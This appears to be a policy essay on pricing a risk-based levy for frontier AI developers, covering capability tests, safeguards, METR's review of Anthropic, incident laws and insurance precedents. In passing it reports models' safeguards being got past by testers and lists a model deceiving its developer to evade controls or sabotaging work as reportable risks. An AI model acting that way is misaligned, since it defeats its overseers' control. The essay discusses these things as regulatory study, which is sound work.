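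Revenue and usage have simpler problems. A company that builds AI into a search engine or an office program has to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI. Usage is easy to count when customers run a model on the developer's computers, but nobody can count it once people have downloaded the model.

### Tests of dangerous capability

Two developers of equal size may have models with very different capabilities. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, as well as independent evaluators, repeat some of these tests.

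The most realistic tests imitate an attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, with and without a model's help. The difference in success rates shows how much the model helps. If 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. A rival model that scored 10 points in a similar test might therefore be more dangerous than this one.

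Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, but their results depend on the set-up (the software, tools and instructions that testers give the model). In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, that attempt used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. So a regulator that used the standard set-up would rank Anthropic's model higher, while one that accepted each developer's best result might rank OpenAI's higher.

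ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but tests of hacking or research ability have the same weakness. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by early 2026 AI agents would solve 54% of the problems in a software repair test with little tuning, and 87% with the best available tuning. The higher figure is more relevant to risk, because a determined attacker would also tune the model. But it depends on the testers' effort and skill, so a developer could look safer merely because it was assigned a less skilful team.

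Developers have also considered a measure from the training process itself. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set limits on AI development. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

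| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A charge based on loss would have been highest for GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable.

A combined index is better but still imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. An index can also miss a specialized skill. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one internal model was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month's progress. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the same model made a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. For some risks, such as a model being able to improve its successors with little human help, the substitution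 test is more informative.

### Safeguards, security and company ratings

A capable model is less dangerous if its developer protects it from theft and stops customers from misusing it. Most large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add protections. Some also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A framework contains promises, so an assessor still has to check whether the developer keeps them.

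Testers can measure some safeguards directly. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. But this took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another, released six months later. Hours of expert effort would be a useful scorecard entry if the same team tested every developer.

Security against theft is suited to inspection because an auditor can check who has access to a model, whether staff need a physical key to log in, and whether an alarm sounds when someone copies a large file.

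Some organizations already combine such evidence into public ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, both published scores for the same five developers:

| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

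These scores are too old to describe the companies now, but they show how far two assessors can agree. In nine pairs of companies, the institute graded one company higher than the other, and SaferAI put eight of those pairs in the same order. The two assessors disagreed more about the size of the gaps. The institute graded Google DeepMind one step below OpenAI, while SaferAI gave it only about three-fifths of OpenAI's score. Setting a levy requires the gaps as well as the order, because the gaps determine how much more one company pays than another.

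The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both organizations relied largely on what the companies had published, so a developer with a well-written policy could get a high rating from both. And because no developer has caused a catastrophe, nobody can check whether low-rated companies are more likely to cause one.

The choice of assessor matters too. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that auditors whom developers select and pay will be tempted to grade leniently, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay, so it would not produce honest scores for the worst disasters.

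### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Ratings based on public documents also miss the models that developers do not release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the nearest thing so far to a bank examiner's visit to an AI developer. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This affects risk because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to understand each one before the next arrives.

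METR assessed Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over just more than eleven weeks, and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. The work took about half a person-year, so a regulator could easily afford to repeat it at every frontier developer.

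Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down requests for information and redact anything not already public.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The part of their evidence based on the capability index varied with the method:

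| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Outsiders without this access had guessed lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Inside access therefore changed the estimate but did not make it precise.

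Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for a related question, saying on average in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why both figures could be right. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, so speeding up the people speeds up the research by much less. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates that researchers might have to work ten times faster to double the pace of progress. A scorecard that didn't specify which speedup it measured could give the same company two very different scores.

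The difference between 1.9 and 2 mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely to be too high than too low, and called a figure above 2 plausible.

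METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

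If a levy had doubled for any developer above a factor of 2, Anthropic would have paid the lower rate based on its public report, but METR's evidence would have put it on the boundary. The estimates vary too widely to settle such a case. A charge that rose gradually from 1 to 3 would depend less on small differences in the estimate.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. It acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

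A regulator would face less of this problem because, like a bank examiner, it could see the evidence without publishing it. It would still have to interpret the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that even new data may not resolve disagreements about automated AI research, because experts start from different assumptions about how such research works.

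METR's record suggests that an outside reviewer can at least tell good evidence from bad. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on whether one of its models might sabotage its work. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The February report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

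These reviews cover only Anthropic, so they cannot show whether it is riskier than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that could allow comparisons: the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access like that of its internal risk teams. The three measures would be useful for a levy if every developer calculated them in the same way.

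### Incident reports

Bad luck aside, a developer that has many accidents is probably less careful than one that has few. Several governments have begun to require reports that a regulator could use to count these accidents.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of event:

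- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

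New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines by the type of harm:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

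Such events should be rare, so a regulator will have little data for comparing developers. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in a year and another reports one. If both were equally careful, there would still be a 37.5% chance of the five incidents splitting at least that unevenly. A regulator would need many years of reports to be confident that the first developer was worse, and by then both would have replaced their models several times.

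The definitions also leave out near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in. McCandlish attributes this gap to the compute threshold, but even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have met any of the four definitions in California, because it apparently injured nobody and happened during a test of hacking ability. Near misses are the most important events for a scoring system to include because they are more common than disasters.

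Allen would model the proposed national incident database partly on aviation's confidential reporting system, which lets pilots and other staff report mistakes. But confidential reports would be more useful for learning which safeguards fail than for charging the company that made the report.

Counting incidents can also penalize careful developers. A developer that monitors its models closely will discover more failures than one that hardly looks, so a charge for each reported incident would make the careful developer pay more and give both a reason to look less.

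### A scorecard for two invented firms

Two hypothetical frontier developers, B and C, have the same exposure base. Because the base already accounts for size, their scorecard measures only danger. Each entry runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more risk.

| Entry | How the regulator scores it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Percentage of a set of dangerous tasks that the firm's best model completes | 30% |
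| Safeguards | 100 if experts get past them at once, 0 if it takes 20 hours or more | 30% |
| Security | Percentage of 20 required protections that auditors cannot confirm | 25% |
| Incidents | 10 points for each one reported in the past year | 15% |

The weights are guesses, because there are no past AI disasters to calculate them from. The risk factor is the total score divided by 40, so a firm that scores 40 pays the standard charge.

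| Entry | B's result | B's score | C's result | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70% of tasks | 70 | 40% of tasks | 40 |
| Safeguards | 8 hours | 60 | 16 hours | 20 |
| Security | 12 of 20 unconfirmed | 60 | 6 of 20 unconfirmed | 30 |
| Incidents | 4 | 40 | 3 | 30 |
| **Weighted total** | | **60** | | **30** |
| **Risk factor** | | **1.5** | | **0.75** |

If the standard charge for firms of their size were $20 million a year, B would pay $30 million and C would pay $15 million.

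Now suppose the regulator made several mistakes like those described above. Testers tuned B's model carefully but used a standard set-up for C's. With equal tuning, C's model also completes 70% of the tasks, an increase as large as the gap between Astra's two scores. The team that tested B's safeguards was more skilled than the team that tested C's, and the same team would have taken 12 hours for B and 10 for C. B had withheld documents that confirm six more of its protections. Two of B's four incidents were minor events that C would not have reported, and C failed to notice two of its own incidents.

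| Entry | B's corrected score | C's corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70 | 70 |
| Safeguards | 40 | 50 |
| Security | 30 | 30 |
| Incidents | 20 | 50 |
| **Weighted total** | **43.5** | **51** |
| **Risk factor** | **1.09** | **1.28** |

C should have paid about $25.5 million and B about $21.8 million, but the original scorecard charged B, the safer firm, twice as much as C.

It took several errors in the same direction to do this. If every entry had a typical error of 20 points and the errors were unrelated, two firms whose true scores were 30 points apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and two firms 10 points apart about a quarter of the time. If an assessor who was too lenient on one entry was equally lenient on all of a firm's entries, the 2% would rise to about 14%. This is a strong argument for having one team assess every developer, so that its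 habits affect all of them alike.

The formula has another flaw, which better measurement would not fix. The developer of a harmless model with no safeguards or security would score 55 and pay almost as much as B. Weak protections matter only if the model is dangerous, so a more realistic formula would multiply capability by the weakness of the protections instead of adding them. However, an error in the capability score would then distort the effect of every other entry.

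### Entries that could support a charge now

A regulator could already use audited spending on compute as an exposure base, perhaps combined with AI revenue. It would have to write rules for what counts, but accountants could apply them, and disputes would be about definitions rather than predictions.

The best facts to base the rate on are ones an inspector can confirm, such as whether a developer has specified protections against theft in place, whether it tests models before using them internally, and whether it lets anyone download a model that has shown dangerous abilities. A regulator could add a fixed surcharge for each missing protection, even without knowing exactly how much risk that protection removes.

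Weil suggests that insurers would also charge more whenever a risk was unclear, which would work as a tax on opacity. The invented scorecard does this by treating an unconfirmed protection as missing. B would lower its risk factor from 1.5 to about 1.31 and save $3.75 million a year by showing auditors the documents it withheld. Such a surcharge would be fair only if developers could show their evidence in confidence, since some secrets, such as the details of security systems, also protect the public.

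Capability tests could support a few broad rate tiers, such as a higher rate for any developer whose best model gives novices substantial help with a biological attack. The same testers would have to examine every developer's models, including internal ones, with the same time and tools, and repeat the tests often. Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it begins a new frontier training run, shows capabilities beyond those already tested, or releases a model for download after keeping it on its own computers.

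Published company ratings are better for checking an official score than for setting one. If a regulator rated a developer the safest in the industry and two outside bodies rated it the worst, someone should find out why. Incident counts should not affect the rate yet either, but a regulator could charge developers for concealing incidents or reporting them late, without charging for those they report on time.

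## Setting the amount when the loss has never happened

Under the scorecard in the previous section, developer B would pay twice as much as developer C, but the standard charge of $20 million was only an illustration. To set a real charge, a regulator would have to estimate how often AI disasters are likely to happen and what they would cost. Insurers have tried to make such estimates for reactor accidents, terrorist attacks and pandemics, with mixed results.

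### How insurers price without loss records

A car insurer can calculate its expected losses from past claims. An insurer with no past claims has to estimate the probability and the cost separately, and usually adds a margin in case it is wrong:

**premium = probability × cost + margin for uncertainty + expenses and profit**

Insurers often use scenarios to estimate the cost of a loss that has never happened. The US government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers, and every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks them what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. Carpenter and colleagues want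 the government to run a similar exercise for AI, and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. But the exercise doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

Engineers estimate the probability with causal models. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and combine the results. In 1966 General Electric used this method to conclude that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because three major subsystems would all have to fail and each had a one-in-100 chance of failing.

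That multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. If a flood that would disable all three subsystems comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of disaster is at least one in 1,000, a thousand times General Electric's figure. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, points out that the Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. An AI developer's protections could also fail together if a thief with one administrator's password could get past several of them.

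Companies hoping to sell reactors to India put the yearly chance of core damage (severe damage to the fuel) below one in a million. Raju found this virtually impossible to reconcile with the accidents that had already happened. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all other studies have found the models behind such estimates too optimistic. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimates that they understate the likelihood of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. GAO warned the NRC not to base its decisions solely or primarily on such models' estimates, and the NRC considers them alongside other evidence, such as safety margins.

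Insurers also rely on their own judgement, and they charge more when they are uncertain. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested for catastrophic AI risks.

### Reactor accidents

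Trout argues that nuclear insurers have priced a rare disaster well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen report of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000. Trout says a 1992 study showed that the insurers had been more accurate, but the original documents support a weaker conclusion.

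The 1981 study, a report for the NRC by Chernick and colleagues, worked backwards from the price:

**probability = premium × share available for large claims ÷ average large claim**

The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor. After expenses and small claims, about $263,000 of this was left for large claims. Chernick and colleagues assumed that a large claim would average $73 million to $93 million, which puts the probability of one between one in 353 and one in 277. Property premiums implied somewhat lower probabilities. After adjusting for investment income and refunds, they settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

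They were studying accidents that would permanently close a reactor and leave it badly contaminated, which is not quite the same as a core melt. More importantly, their premiums dated from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American commercial reactors of the main type had operated for 517 reactor-years and had one such accident, so insurers could have arrived at a figure close to one in 400 from that record alone.

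Taylor (1992) reported in an NRC staff memo, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, that the probability had fallen since the 1970s, but warned that its absolute level was very uncertain. The memo does not mention insurers.

Premiums set before the Three Mile Island accident provide a fairer test. In 1973 the insurance expert Herbert Denenberg calculated the probability they implied, for a hearing on whether to license that plant. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, explains that insurers charged $1,000 for each $1 million of cover above $40 million. Expenses took 42% of this, leaving $580 for claims, which implied a probability of about one in 1,700 that insurers would have to pay out the $1 million.

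Insurers charged more for the first few million dollars of cover, because smaller accidents are more likely. Three Mile Island had produced $25 million in settled claims when Wood was writing. For an accident that expensive, the insurers' prices implied a chance of about one in 1,060 per reactor-year, while the Rasmussen report implied one in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident in that time was 38% by the insurers' figure but only 1.5% by the Rasmussen figure.

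This is evidence in the insurers' favour, though it comes from a single accident. The price may also have been the insurers' minimum charge rather than an estimate of risk. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, and insurers charged that rate for all cover between $40 million and $95 million.

Reactors have since operated for much longer. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors through the end of 2012, five of which released large amounts of radioactive material. There have been none since, and the IAEA (2025) puts the world's total operating experience at about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024.

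| Estimate | Chance per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,200 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1981 | 1 in 400 | 50 |
| Premiums in 1973 | 1 in 1,700 | 12 |
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| **Actual record: core damage** | **1 in 2,500** | **8** |
| **Actual record: large releases** | **1 in 4,000** | **5** |

The 1981 premiums implied about six times as many core-damage accidents as have happened, and the Rasmussen report implied about an eighth as many. The Rasmussen report was closer if only large releases are counted. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, which, like the actual rate, falls between those two estimates. The 1973 premiums were the closest of these estimates, perhaps by luck.

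These comparisons are rough. Three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima within days of each other, and an insurer covering the whole site would count them as one. The Rasmussen report was about American reactors, but Chernobyl was a Soviet design. American reactors have operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one such accident. Over that many reactor-years, the 1981 premiums would imply about 12 accidents, and the Rasmussen report would imply about 0.25. But reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, so the insurers could have been right about the reactors of 1981.

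The insurers were therefore much less wrong than the official model before the first big accident, but later experience does not clearly favour either. For a fund, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Premiums based on a risk of one in 400 would have overcharged operators about sixfold, while premiums based on one in 20,000 would have raised about an eighth of the money needed.

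### What near misses can add

An analyst can also estimate the probability from near misses, by judging how likely each one was to become a disaster and adding up the results. One such study, which the NRC (1982) sent to its licensing boards, estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the insurers' figure. The main contributors to that estimate were Three Mile Island, a fire at another plant and an instrument failure at a third.

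INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, replied that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to the NRC (1983), INPO had added operating experience up to 1982 without adding any near misses from 1979 onwards, and had lowered the estimate to reflect the expected effect of safety improvements. INPO's correction would bring the estimate much closer to the Rasmussen report's.

An AI regulator could face similar arguments about events such as the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose developers have five serious near misses a year. If each has a one-in-500 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1%. If the chance is thirty times lower, as the developers might argue, the yearly figure falls to about 0.03%, and the charge falls with it. Better incident reports would establish how many near misses there were, but not how likely each was to become a disaster.

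### Terrorism and pandemics

Trout concludes from several kinds of insurance that insurers price risks fairly well once they recognize them, even with poor data, but fail badly when they don't foresee a risk. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Cyber insurers had not expected criminals to exploit the sudden move to working from home. Before the September 11 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, most had included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge.

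The distinction is useful but much easier to draw after a loss. Terrorists had carried out attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, so insurers knew about terrorism, but they had not imagined an attack on the scale of September 11. Many business insurers had also thought about pandemics and believed their policies excluded them, until courts ruled otherwise.

Life insurers' success is also weak evidence about pricing without data, because they could use records of earlier epidemics. When a loss is rare, profits are little evidence that an insurer charged enough. Suppose an insurer prices a disaster as a one-in-1,000 annual risk when the true chance is one in 100. It would still have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and during those years it would look careful and profitable. Even Three Mile Island used only about half of the liability cover then available,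 so nobody has tested whether nuclear premiums were high enough for a worse accident.

By Trout's reasoning, insurers should be able to price the dangers that people already discuss, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. But a regulator setting a levy could still miss some causes of harm. For example, it might price attacks that use AI but overlook the losses if thousands of businesses depended on one model and it failed. Trout suggests requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government's help. That would probably catch some omissions, but a fund would be safer if the law defined its coverage by the harm done instead of by a list of scenarios.

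### Attempts to quantify an AI disaster

Estimates of the worst cyberattacks already vary enormously, mainly because they measure different things. Trout collects several, including these:

| Year | Losses counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Economic losses to the world's financial sector, in a 1-in-100-year event | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses in the United States, in selected scenarios | $23.8 billion |
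| 2023 | Insured losses in the United States, in a 1-in-250-year event | $30 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses in the United States over five years, in selected scenarios | $1.1 trillion |

Trout thinks most of the difference might disappear if they all used the same definitions. A levy would have the same problem, so the law would have to specify whose losses count and for how long.

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks attacks into steps. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation combines these estimates. In an invented example, 100 groups that each attack twice a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $50 million of damage each time they succeed would cause $100 million of expected harm a year.

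The weakness of this method is that the uncertainties multiply too. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine. The expected harm could then be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million. The model would still help identify which step a safeguard should block.

For biological misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. It fell to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

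If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, the extra 1.2 percentage points would add $12 billion a year to expected harm. The safeguards would cut this to $1 billion. A levy based on the survey would therefore depend mostly on whether the safeguards were in place, but AI developers don't control the companies that sell DNA. The figures are also opinions, and the event is too rare to check them against.

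Forecasters disagree even more about the most extreme outcomes. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record, gave 2.1%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the years, the two estimates come to about 0.16% and 0.03% a year.

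Analysts must think of a disaster before they can give it a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should write detailed scenarios, explaining what causes each disaster and what might prevent it, and another should estimate their likelihood and cost. This work would proceed in parallel for several kinds of risk.

Keeping the two groups independent is sensible, because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Carpenter and colleagues offer a procedure, not an estimate, and accept that it can't remove the deep uncertainty. The procedure would probably help a regulator more in deciding what a fund should cover than in setting the rate.

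### Pricing $2 billion of cover

Suppose a developer needs $2 billion of cover, and any disaster would use up all of it. Given the estimates above, it is hard to rule out a yearly probability of 0.1%, 1% or even 10% for a less extreme disaster. At the rate insurers suggested for much smaller policies, 6% to 10% of cover, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year.

| Yearly chance of a disaster | Expected loss per year | Premium compared with expected loss |
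|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | 60–100 times as much |
| 1% | $20 million | 6–10 times as much |
| 10% | $200 million | 0.6–1 times as much |

The premium would be far too high in the first case and too low in the third. It could still be reasonable, because an insurer that can't tell which case is true has to allow for all of them. If it considered the three equally likely, its expected loss would be their average, $74 million a year. The 10% case accounts for nine-tenths of that figure, so the argument over the charge would mostly be about whether a 10% chance was realistic.

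The estimate would improve only slowly with experience. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, 90% if it is 1%, and 35% if it is 10%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but would barely help to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

A correct premium would not guarantee that a fund had enough money to pay for a disaster. At $20 million a year, a fund would take 100 years to collect $2 billion, ignoring interest. If a $2 billion disaster happened in the fifth year, the fund would have $100 million. A public fund would need to borrow, buy reinsurance or charge much more in its early years.

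### Dividing a $20 billion bill

Now suppose a disaster has happened and the developer responsible has gone bankrupt, leaving $20 billion of damage unpaid. Two other developers, B and C, must share the bill. B has an exposure base of 30 units and C has 20. As on the original scorecard, B's risk factor is 1.5 and C's is 0.75.

**share of the bill = (exposure × risk factor) ÷ total of exposure × risk factor for all firms**

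B's weighted exposure is 45 and C's is 15, so B pays three-quarters of the bill:

| Basis for dividing the bill | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|
| Original risk factors (1.5 and 0.75) | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Factors reversed (0.75 and 1.5) | $8.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Size only | $12 billion | $8 billion |

The bills depend only on the ratio between the two risk factors, so the regulator can set them without knowing how likely the disaster was. If it doubled both factors, the bills would stay the same. Reversing the ratio would move $6.4 billion from one company to the other.

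With the previous section's corrected factors of about 1.09 for B and 1.28 for C, B would owe about $11.2 billion and C about $8.8 billion. Dividing the bill by size alone comes within $0.8 billion of these amounts, while the original scores are off by $3.8 billion. Scaling a shared bill to risk is therefore worthwhile only if the scores are more accurate than the original ones.

### The information each design needs

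A fund that collects premiums in advance has to estimate the absolute probability of a loss if it wants its charges to match expected losses. If developers instead split the bill after a disaster, only their relative risks need to be estimated, because the loss has already fixed the total. A flat charge can be set without estimating either the probability of a loss or the developers' relative risks.

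| Design | Yearly probability of a disaster? | Relative risk of each firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid fund with premiums equal to expected losses | Yes | Yes |
| Shared bill after a loss, scaled to risk | No | Yes |
| Flat charge to raise a chosen amount | No | No |

The federal terrorism insurance programme uses a flat charge that is collected after an attack. If insured losses are below thresholds set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it has spent by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance premiums. The Treasury therefore doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack in advance.

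A mutual that can bill its members after a loss can also manage with a poor estimate of how likely the loss is. Chernick and colleagues tried to infer one nuclear mutual's estimate of the risk from its prices. The mutual could demand up to 14 times a member's yearly premium after an accident, so its prices were consistent with anything from one accident in 277 reactor-years to one in 2,173. An AI mutual with similar powers could start with a low premium, as long as its members could pay the later bill.

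A government could also set the total levy first and use risk scores only to divide it, as European deposit insurers do. This would avoid an argument over the probability of catastrophe, but the total would still determine how much a developer saved by reducing its risk. Suppose two equal developers each cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and the government decides to raise $20 million from them. If one halves its risk, expected harm falls by $50 million, but that developer saves only $3.3 million, because its share of the levy falls from a half to a third.

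## Gaming, legal challenge and pressure to undercharge

Under that last design, a developer whose risk score fell by half would save $3.3 million a year, whether or not its models had become safer. A developer can save money by lowering its score without reducing its risk, by challenging the charge in court, or by persuading politicians to cut the charge.

### Banks' disputed deposit figures

After the bank failures of 2023, the FDIC based its special assessment on the uninsured deposits that banks had reported for the end of 2022. Banks could no longer move those deposits, but they could still revise the figures. By August 2023, 117 companies had done so, lowering the total by a net $281 billion (Sagalow and Tariq, 2023, *Banks race to restate uninsured deposit totals after FDIC guidance*). Bank of America made the largest cut, $125 billion, which was worth $310 million in lower charges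 according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2023). Huntington reduced its figure from $84.6 billion to $50.9 billion, according to S&P Global.

Some of these corrections may have been justified. Bank of America said it had removed internal accounts that it should never have reported. But in July 2023 the FDIC warned that some banks had wrongly left out their subsidiaries' deposits, and others had left out deposits backed by collateral. The FDIC explained in a letter, quoted in National Law Review's *FDIC Issues Reminder to Banks on Reporting of Uninsured Deposits* (2023), that collateral does not make a deposit insured. Most of the banks that revised their figures after the warning revised them upward, but Bank of America did not plan to reverse its cut.

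The banks' complaint about the measure was reasonable, because a subsidiary is unlikely to join a run on its parent's bank, so its deposits are probably safer than an unrelated depositor's. According to bankregblog's *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment*, the FDIC replied that the stability of such deposits depended on several factors, and that it could not separate these deposits out using existing reports.

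The timing was a warning sign because so many banks found errors only once the figure affected their bills. One lawyer told Sagalow and Tariq that the figure "didn't really matter before". An AI regulator could collect and audit each measure for a year or two before charging for it, and would then notice a sudden improvement when the charges began.

Competitors can also expose gaming. Banking Dive reports that Zions, a regional bank, complained to the FDIC that large banks were refiling lower figures. The FDIC had to recover a fixed loss, and it later explained that its original rule let it extend the collection period if corrected figures reduced what it collected. Other banks could therefore end up paying more when one bank lowered its figures. Dividing a fixed total among AI developers would give them the same reason to watch one another.

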